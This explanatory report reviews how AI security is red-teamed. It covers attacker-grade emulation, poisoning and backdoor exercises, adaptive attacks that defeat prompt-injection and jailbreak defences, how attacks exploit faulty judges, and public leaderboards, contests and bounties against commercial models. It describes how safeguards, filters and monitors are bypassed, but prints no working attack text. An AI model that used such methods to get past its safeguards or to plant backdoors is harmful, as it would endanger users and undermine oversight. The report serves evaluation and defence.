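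Imitating even an OC3 attacker takes more effort than the minimum rules for finance require. Under DORA, an external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. Three people working full-time for 12 weeks provide 36 person-weeks of effort, while an OC3 group of ten professionals working for four months provides about 170. Banks may hire larger teams, but if a report states only that "the bank completed a red team exercise", readers cannot tell which kind of attacker the exercise imitated.

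*AI Security Priorities* recommends separate specifications for each grade of attacker from OC3 to OC5. Each specification would state the red team's size, expertise, budget and available time, and list the permitted tactics, which should include running malicious code, deceiving employees and getting into buildings. Vague guidance would allow a developer to hire a small team, forbid most of these tactics and still claim to have met the requirement. But developers may refuse to adopt very rigid rules.

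The testers would also need to know how AI companies work. A conventional team might overlook the intermediate copies of the weights, or fail to ask whether an intruder could use the developer's own AI tools to speed up the attack.

The recommendations on repairs are stricter than DORA's. For example, a specification might allow two weeks to fix an urgent vulnerability and four weeks for a high-priority one, followed by a retest. It should also include instructions for handling weaknesses that the testers noticed but could not exploit in time. This matters for an AI developer because an OC5 team could have years to find a way to exploit them.

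Irregular, which employs three of the paper's contributors, could profit from this advice. Two of the three co-founded the company and hold shares in it, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings. The paper discloses these interests, and RAND asked reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations to check it for bias. The statement that no company can fully imitate OC5 does not promote Irregular's services, but the company would benefit from demand for larger and more frequent exercises. Nevo's similar view of commercial testers, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, adds little independent support because Nevo is also a senior author of the paper.

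### What a head start can show

Testers who cannot match an attacker's abilities can start with some of the access and information that the attacker would have obtained. For OC5 exercises, *AI Security Priorities* suggests giving them an insider's login, access that simulates the use of an unknown software flaw, entry to buildings and full knowledge of the system.

Some weapon officials told GAO that their test results were unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this objection because enemies do not share the testers' limits on time and money, which the access was meant to make up for.

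Whether the objection is fair depends on how people use the result. Suppose an AI developer runs ten exercises in which testers start with an engineer's login, and they copy the weights in six. The estimated chance of theft, given such a login, is then 60%. If a foreign state has a 50% chance of obtaining a login, its chance of stealing the weights by this route is 30%. If it has a 5% chance, the figure is 3%. The exercises don't measure how likely the state is to obtain a login, so it would be misleading to present 60% as the chance of a real theft. But the developer could not dismiss the result as unrealistic, because the controls that should have contained a stolen login failed in most of the exercises.

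Different head starts leave different parts of the defence untested.

| Head start | What it replaces | What a theft of the weights would show | What the exercise leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's login | Recruiting an insider or stealing a password | One compromised account is enough to reach the weights | Staff vetting and defences against deception |
| Control of one server | Breaking in through an unknown flaw | The developer cannot contain the loss of that server | Whether defenders would notice the break-in |
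| Full design documents | Months of spying | The controls fail against someone who understands them | How hard it is to learn the design |
| Entry to a building | Getting past guards and locks | The controls inside the building are too weak | Physical security at the entrance |

A simulated software flaw can distort the result in either direction. If the developer hands over control of a server, the testers skip a break-in that might have triggered an alarm, so the defences may look weaker than they are. But testers with only one simulated flaw may also fail where a real OC5 operation would succeed, because that operation would probably have other unknown flaws to use later in the attack, perhaps including one in the monitoring tools.

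If a red team given a head start fails to steal the weights, the exercise therefore shows only that the remaining defences held against that team with that access, not that the system would withstand OC5. A successful theft is more conclusive, because if a commercial team can steal the weights from an SL5 system using access that an OC5 operation could easily obtain, the operation could probably steal them too. One theft would not disprove that the system meets SL5, which is meant to stop most OC5 attacks, but repeated thefts would be strong evidence that it doesn't.

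The timing of the help also affects what evaluators learn. Under DORA, testers receive a leg-up only when they cannot continue on their own. An AI developer could instead use a fixed schedule, with six weeks of attacks from outside followed by six weeks with an engineer's login. The first period would test the outer defences, and the second the inner ones, even if the outer defences had held. The final report would need to state what help the testers received and when, since readers could otherwise think that testers who used the login to steal something had broken in unaided.

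### Exercises that tamper with a model

An attacker may want to change a model secretly instead of stealing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "integrity" to mean a system's freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Attackers could make a model less capable or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure code whenever it recognises a government project.

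Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise red team exercises against this threat. Intelligence agency teams would test the security of developers' infrastructure, while private machine learning security companies would try to poison frontier models. The agencies could help ease the shortage of testers able to imitate OC5.

These exercises need both network specialists and machine learning specialists because one attack may require the skills of both. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, foreign agents steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company and study how it filters its training data. They then publish large amounts of harmful data that will pass through the filters. A network specialist could steal the passwords but might need a machine learning specialist to work out which data would change the model in the intended way, and the machine learning specialist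 might never get access to the filters without those passwords.

Some poisoning attacks don't require breaking into a developer's network, so a developer that keeps out every intruder can still be exposed to them. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

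An integrity exercise is also harder to score than a simulated theft. Testers can prove a theft by producing the file, but to prove tampering they have to wait until the model has trained on their data, check that its behaviour has changed, and see whether the developer finds the tampering. The developer can find it by inspecting the data, examining the finished model or monitoring the model in use. If the testers get into the data store unnoticed but a filter removes everything they planted, the network defences have failed but the model is still intact. The results should therefore record whether a defence stopped the attack and, if so, which one.

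Poisoning a real frontier model could ruin an expensive training run and endanger the model's users. A safer exercise would use a smaller model that nobody will deploy and a harmless backdoor, such as one that makes the model print a particular word. This would test the developer's filters and inspections at a reasonable cost, but the results might not apply to a much larger model. For the network half of the exercise, the testers could still use the developer's real systems and place a marked but harmless file in the data store to prove they could have altered its contents.

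## Controlled attack experiments on models and their defences

Adversarial machine learning evaluation is the part of security testing that most resembles a laboratory experiment. Testers can attack an AI model thousands of times under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a bank or a government agency. They can also change one condition at a time, for example by repeating the same attacks with and without a filter.

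### How an experiment works

Experimenters start with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can change. They choose a goal, such as making an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They then search for the input or training data that best achieves the goal within a set limit on queries, time or computing power, and score the outcome.

For image classifiers, the search has a standard mathematical form:

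maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the model. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed ε. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is for the changed image. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice.

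A model is secure on a given image only if its answer stays correct under every allowed change to that image. A search cannot cover all of these changes, as a certificate of robustness does, so experimenters can report only the worst one they found. A weak search therefore makes a model look more secure than it is.

OWASP AI Exchange's online guide *AI security testing* says the limit and the budget should reflect what a real attacker could do. If images come straight from a low-resolution camera, an attacker has little chance to make small, precise changes to them. In one of the guide's examples, a model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The attacker cannot steal the model, and trial and error against it produces nothing harmful. But the threat model includes a machine learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on other horse photographs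 and searches for images that fool it. Some of these also fool the real model, one in a harmful way, so the system fails the test.

Experiments on language models are harder to run and to score. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so methods that make many small improvements work less reliably. An attacker can usually send any text, so there is also no natural equivalent of ε, and experimenters limit the number of attempts instead. Success is less clear than it is with a wrong label, because people can disagree about whether an answer gives real help with a crime. Experimenters often have thousands of answers to score, so they usually use another model, called the judge, which also makes mistakes.

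### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and privacy

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds crafted inputs to a finished model, as in the stop sign example. Language models face the related threats of jailbreaks, in which the user gets the model to break its own rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that override its intended ones. The attacker often hides these instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user.

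Poisoning attacks change the training data or the model itself, and each trial of an attack on the data costs a training run.

NIST classes model extraction as a privacy attack. Experimenters can score it by how closely the attacker's copy agrees with the original model and how many queries the attacker needed to build it. Other privacy attacks try to reconstruct training data or find out whether it included a particular person's record. If half of the records in a test came from the training data, an attacker who classifies records correctly half the time has done no better than guessing.

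NIST points out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in some areas of cryptography. Organisations adopt most defences because they appear to work, so the quality of the experiments that test them matters a great deal.

### How tested defences fell

A fixed attack test uses a set of inputs collected beforehand, often before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack for it. A filter that blocks 300 known malicious prompts would pass a fixed test made up of those prompts, but an adaptive attacker would keep rewording a prompt until it got through.

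Research on image classifiers showed that fixed tests can be misleading. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered images. The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which attackers use to find the small changes that increase a model's error fastest. Standard attacks failed without a useful gradient, but images that could fool the models still existed. The team found other ways to search for them, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

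Many researchers then began to attack their own defences adaptively, but they still missed weaknesses. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Designers may lack the skill to break their own work, and they have little reason to keep trying once an attack has failed.

A similar case is Circuit Breakers, a way of training language models to resist jailbreaks. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and raised its success rate to 100% on both models released with the defence.

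### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the broadest test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They argued that language model defences were being evaluated less well than image classifiers had been a decade earlier, because designers reused old lists of malicious prompts or ran general attacks that weren't tailored to the defence.

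They chose twelve defences that take four approaches:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the instructions that the model receives. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any outside text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
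- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions again, the orders probably came from the outside text.

The team had four kinds of attacker and picked those most likely to succeed against each defence. The first used gradients, which the researchers still consider unreliable for text. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed an attack, saw its score and tried again, and further training reinforced whatever had worked. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth kind was human, with more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

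Most designers had reported attack success rates near zero for their defences. The search attack raised MetaSecAlign's rate from the reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it bypassed StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case. The next table gives results for the other defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters malicious instructions while doing office tasks.

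| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
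| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The row without a defence is needed to interpret the others. The fixed attack's lowest success rate against the instruction-based defences, the 1% that Nasr and colleagues highlight, comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, and MetaSecAlign alone held the same attack to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a fixed test like this cannot show whether a defence adds anything.

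Nasr and colleagues write that the instruction-based defences made the models no more robust, but the table shows that Spotlighting cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap with 80 scenarios, although results varied a lot between runs and the team expects that a larger budget would break this model too. PIGuard lowered the success rate by more than 25 percentage points on both models, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

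Switching from the fixed attack to the search attack helped the attacker more than knowing how the defence worked. When MELON defended another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Human participants as a group did even better than the search attack. In the 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one person always succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

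The study shows that all twelve defences can fail badly. It does not show what resources a real attacker would need to break them, because the researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

### Defences that have held

Follow-up work in 2026 mostly confirms that filters and training are weak against adaptive attackers. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive jailbreak attack succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended agent, 97.9% with the filter Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with the newer defence SafeHarbor. The paper concludes that adaptation defeats both defences, but against a different adaptive attack, Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate from 50% to 39.9% and SafeHarbor cut it to 35.2%.

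Defences have worked better when ordinary software makes the final decision. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, revising its strategy after each response. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited the filter because the developers knew in advance what it had to protect. A program that recognises every dangerous answer to a chemistry question would be much harder to write.

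Other defences control what an agent may do. CaMeL keeps outside text from changing the agent's plan, so a malicious email may corrupt a summary but cannot add a bank transfer. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their experiment because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That reason is sound, but five members of the team had helped design CaMeL, so CaMeL still needs a determined attack by outsiders. CaMeL also lowered an agent's task completion rate from 84% to 77% in results cited by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

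Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules. Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attack instead, so a lower success rate suggests that the adaptive attack was poor. The researchers wrote only one attack template, used a small model and describe their result as a single small-scale data point.

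*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives a proof for a boundary that stops untrusted text from authorising actions, and all 12 adaptive attempts to get past it failed. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, so most of the confidence comes from the proof. A separate defence, which has no proof, stopped 94% of fixed attacks in tests and did somewhat worse against adaptive ones. The successful attacks could change the task or format, for example by producing a haiku, but could not authorise an action.

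### Several success rates from the same data

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack reaches its goal. The choice between attempts and targets can greatly change the result. If experimenters make 20 attempts to get a model to fulfil each of five forbidden requests, and one attempt succeeds for each request, the success rate is 5% by attempts and 100% by targets.

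| Request | Successful attempts out of 20 | First success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Attempt 1 |
| B | 3 | Attempt 4 |
| C | 1 | Attempt 17 |
| D | 0 | None |
| E | 0 | None |

The attacker succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts, so the success rate per attempt is 14%. The attacker succeeded at least once on three of the five requests, so the rate per target is 60%. With a budget of five attempts per request, the rate per target would be 40%, and with a single attempt it would be 20%. All four figures are correct, so a developer and a critic could each report the one that suits them.

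Published studies have directly compared attack success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request and needed to succeed only once, while the older one was scored on a single answer. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would count as a success 98% of the time.

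Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without any attack, using a setting that makes its answers very varied. The model fulfilled 83% of the requests at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent success may therefore come from repetition.

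Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 99%. The lower observed rate suggests that some targets were far more resistant than others, so the single-attempt rate is a poor measure of the danger, even when extrapolated to repeated attempts.

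Per-attempt success rates in a contest can make a useful defence look harmful. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 43.7% succeeded when Spotlighting protected it. The contest rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting variations, and the rates partly reflect how often they did so.

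Success rates can also change from one session to the next because models answer with some randomness (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*). A useful report would therefore state the number of attempts per target, the number of repeated runs and what counted as a success.

### Automated tools and faulty judges

Several tools automate these experiments. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak send attacks to a language model and score its answers, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Counterfit also work on other kinds of model. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an agent from their company, Dreadnode. A tester describes the goal in plain language, and the agent chooses among more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods, then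 runs the test. Its attacks succeeded about 85% of the time against Meta's Llama Scout. Such tools make frequent testing cheaper, but a tool that only repeats known attacks can miss new ones, as any fixed test can, and a high score is reliable only if the answers were judged accurately.

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence about judges. The researchers used AVISE, an open-source framework for automated security tests, to run 25 jailbreak conversations against each of nine models, first from a fixed script and then with a language model that adjusted each message to the target's last reply. A small language model judged the results, and the researchers checked all of them by hand.

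| Version of the attack | Successes according to the judge | Successes according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 60 of 225 | 19 of 225 |
| Adjusted to the replies | 113 of 225 | 108 of 225 |

Adjusting the messages nearly doubled the judge's count of successes and raised the human count more than fivefold. For one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge's count moved in the wrong direction, falling from 13 to 10 while the human count rose from 2 to 6. The paper's abstract gives the judge's accuracy as 92%, but this applies only to the adjusted attack, and its accuracy on the fixed script was 79%.

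Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for such errors. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When few attacks succeed, false positives make up most of the reported successes. On the fixed script, the judge had a false positive rate of 21%, so it would have reported a success rate of about 21% even if every attack had failed. This matters most for strong defences, where the true attack success rate should be close to zero.

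A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still report different attack success rates for them. Suppose that attacks on each model truly succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 30% on the first model, it would report a success rate of 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second, it would report 46%. The second model would look safer only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

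Experimenters can correct the measured rate by checking a sample of answers by hand and solving the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The sample used to measure a judge's error rates has to come from the same kind of attack as the count being corrected. If Lempinen and colleagues had corrected the judge's count on the fixed script using its error rates on the adjusted attack, they would have estimated a success rate of 20%, when the true rate by their own count was 8%.

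An attack can also learn to exploit the judge. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against StruQ, it learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which was little evidence of how well the defence worked, so they checked all their reported successes by hand. The requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political requests from a published test and found only one that would clearly break the provider's policy if answered.

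Even with a perfect judge, 25 conversations per model are too few to rank models with similar attack success rates. AVISE's judge counted two successes against Qwen 3.5 (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%) and three against Nemotron 3 Super (4% to 30%), so the intervals overlap almost entirely.

### What a result means for a standard

These experiments are most informative about a standard when they test a control it names. The draft SL5 standard, for example, requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks, which they could do with PromptGuard. In the AgentDojo scenarios, the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% of the time with PromptGuard and 100% without it, which is direct evidence that the control is insufficient.

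The broken detectors shift the burden of proof to anyone who wants a standard to depend on a detector, though a few failures do not prove that every detector must fail. These failures do not count against the whole draft, which does not rely on screening alone.

Experiments with jailbreaks and prompt injections provide much less evidence about access to model weights. Extraction experiments are more relevant because they can show how many queries an attacker needs to build a useful copy of a model, and so whether a query limit is low enough to prevent it.

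A deployed system may be safer than the same model in a laboratory. The provider can limit queries, look for patterns that suggest an attack and ban accounts. It can also keep its detectors' confidence scores secret, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave these to their search attack. Suppose that monitoring catches 5% of failed attempts and the provider immediately bans each attacker it catches. An attacker who needs 14 attempts, the median for Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a 51% chance of getting that far. One who needs 110, the median for MELON on GPT-5 Mini, has a 0.4% chance. A defence that only slows an attack can therefore be valuable when combined with monitoring.

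Bans have less effect if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone planning a prompt injection could buy the same product, practise on a private account and send the victim only the finished text. Opening another account after a ban may cost very little. For jailbreaks, an attacker could practise on a model with public weights and hope that the attack transfers to the target model.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to attack the system through its normal interface, with the same filters, tools and permissions as in production. If an attack succeeds but triggers an alert, they should consider whether the response would come in time. For example, an alert may be enough if it stops an agent from emailing out a password, but it is little help an hour after the email is sent.

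Results can also fail to carry over from one model to another. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the same attack, within a fixed limit on queries, succeeded 2% of the time against one model and 100% against three others. Another attack, which used prompts written by a language model, succeeded 39% of the time against the first model. A developer that replaces the model behind a product would need to repeat the experiment, even if every filter and rule around the model stayed the same.

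## Attacks on deployed models: competitions, bounties and cost to break

Anyone with an account can attack a commercial AI product, including the filters and monitors around its model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, attacked four leading products in June and July 2026. It broke two of them for less than $300 each, and the other two withstood its attacks.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

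For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidate attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team used the candidates to seek answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

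A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it gets usable help with at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Because testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much, the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain and kept the candidates that worked on at least half. It then repeated the process with 24 new requests and tested the remaining candidates on all 72.

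| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 77% of the expert's candidates broke Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an experienced attacker would probably pay much less than $58.

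FAR.AI describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly true. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol started at a medium reasoning setting, while the other two models ran at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that resisted the attacks at a disadvantage.

The AI judge that scored the answers is a bigger concern. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and miss the 75% bar. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The judge does not miss every such attack, because ten expert candidates passed the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Its errors also do not explain the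 clean results for Claude and GPT, because people found no real jailbreaks in 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### What the price measures

The headline price is FAR.AI's total spending on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the spending of someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first success:

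cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in 20 works, and the attacker screens each candidate with eight attempts. Screening costs 20 × 8 × $0.10 = $16, and confirming the successful candidate on about 100 requests adds $10. The full calculation also gives a higher cost when the successful candidates are near-duplicates, because the attacker then has fewer distinct working attacks.

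The estimated cost of a break depends heavily on the method used. In Grok 4.5's cyber domain, the simple average is $24, the one-at-a-time estimate is $206, and an attacker who tested every candidate in full without screening would spend $954. All three methods rank the models in the same order, but the ranking of domains changes. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average and the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the other two estimates.

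FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". A jailbreak counts if it works in just one domain, and none met the threshold against Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 figure for the models FAR.AI did not break is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of breaking them. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects how much FAR.AI searched, not how strong each model is. Some attackers could also succeed for much less than the average. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for $1,400 or less.

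None of these prices includes the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. They also depend on what providers charge for access, so a provider that halved its prices would halve the cost to break its model without weakening any safeguard. Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a given attacker would pay.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces dangerous help in the five domains. Unlike RAND's levels, which specify controls, the standard specifies attacks and lets each developer decide how to stop them. Timm and colleagues recommend several controls, including independent filters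 and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but the standard requires none in particular.

The leaderboard tests whether products conform to the standard, but not whether the standard is good enough. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not conform, so their failures are not evidence against it. Testing the standard would require attacking the two conforming models with methods outside the list, most obviously adaptive attacks. FAR.AI left these out because they cost too much to run at this scale, although it notes that they can be especially effective against the most robust models.

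The results show that the standard is achievable, since two developers already sell products that withstood its attacks. FAR.AI did not test any model with and without a particular safeguard, so the results do not show which safeguards stopped the attacks. Timm and colleagues accept that meeting the standard does not guarantee security.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued a directive that led the company to shut off access to the model. According to the security company F5 (2026), Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make the model identify a small number of known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that users regained access on 1 July, after the jailbreak had been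 addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Even if the jailbreak had still worked, a test that counts only attacks with a 75% success rate across a domain could have excluded it.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them, but its announcement still includes only the July results. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026 this was 5.7% for chemical misuse of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates do not show whether any one attack works on most requests in a domain, so they are not enough to determine whether either model would meet the Minimal Standard.

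### A public competition on AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company, also runs public contests. It held one in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as the largest public red teaming competition to date. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for example by trying to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes.

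Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers measured success by user session, which gave a rate of 12.7%. Participants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The total of 62,000 is a poor measure of how weak the agents were. Some prizes rewarded the number of breaks, which gave participants a reason to reuse a successful attack with small changes. Twice as many participants might also have produced twice as many breaks against the same models. The organisers warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model joined late, when participants had presumably learned what worked. The prize money comes to less than $3 per break, which is not comparable with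 FAR.AI's $58 because most of the contest's breaks got an agent to misbehave in one scenario and were not reusable across a whole domain.

The contest was most valuable for its follow-up test, in which the organisers ran 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. This is better evidence that different developers' models share weaknesses than the high rates on contest models, which were expected because the organisers had chosen attacks that worked.

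Gray Swan keeps the collection private so that developers cannot train their models on it. Nineteen of its contests now supply attacks for its tracker, so an attack that breaks one model can be used to test later ones.

### The classifier bounty

A bounty pays people who break a system in a specified way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two such tests of filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The first offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

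In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. The system withstood their attempts for five days, but then four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline universal, and paid $55,000 in total.

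The demonstration was easier in some respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could have repaired them. Even so, the second test shows that the first proved little. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of work on average, a 3,000-hour contest has a 44% chance of finding none.

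Anthropic has since replaced the filters with ones that refuse far fewer harmless requests. It reports that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system, made 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But if the new filters were exactly as weak as the old ones, red-teamers would still find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The rate of serious vulnerabilities is better evidence of improvement, because Anthropic says it is the lowest of any method the company has evaluated.

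### Why an unclaimed prize proves little

A prize attracts only work that seems worth the money. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour could certainly break a system in 300 hours. That time is worth $30,000, so a $15,000 prize would not be worth pursuing. The prize would go unclaimed, but a criminal group that valued the result at $1 million would still do the work.

People may enter contests for reputation or out of curiosity as well as for money, so a contest can be a stronger test than its prize suggests. The February demonstration, for example, began without a cash prize, and Anthropic announced one two days later. But someone who plans to use or sell a jailbreak has a reason not to report it.

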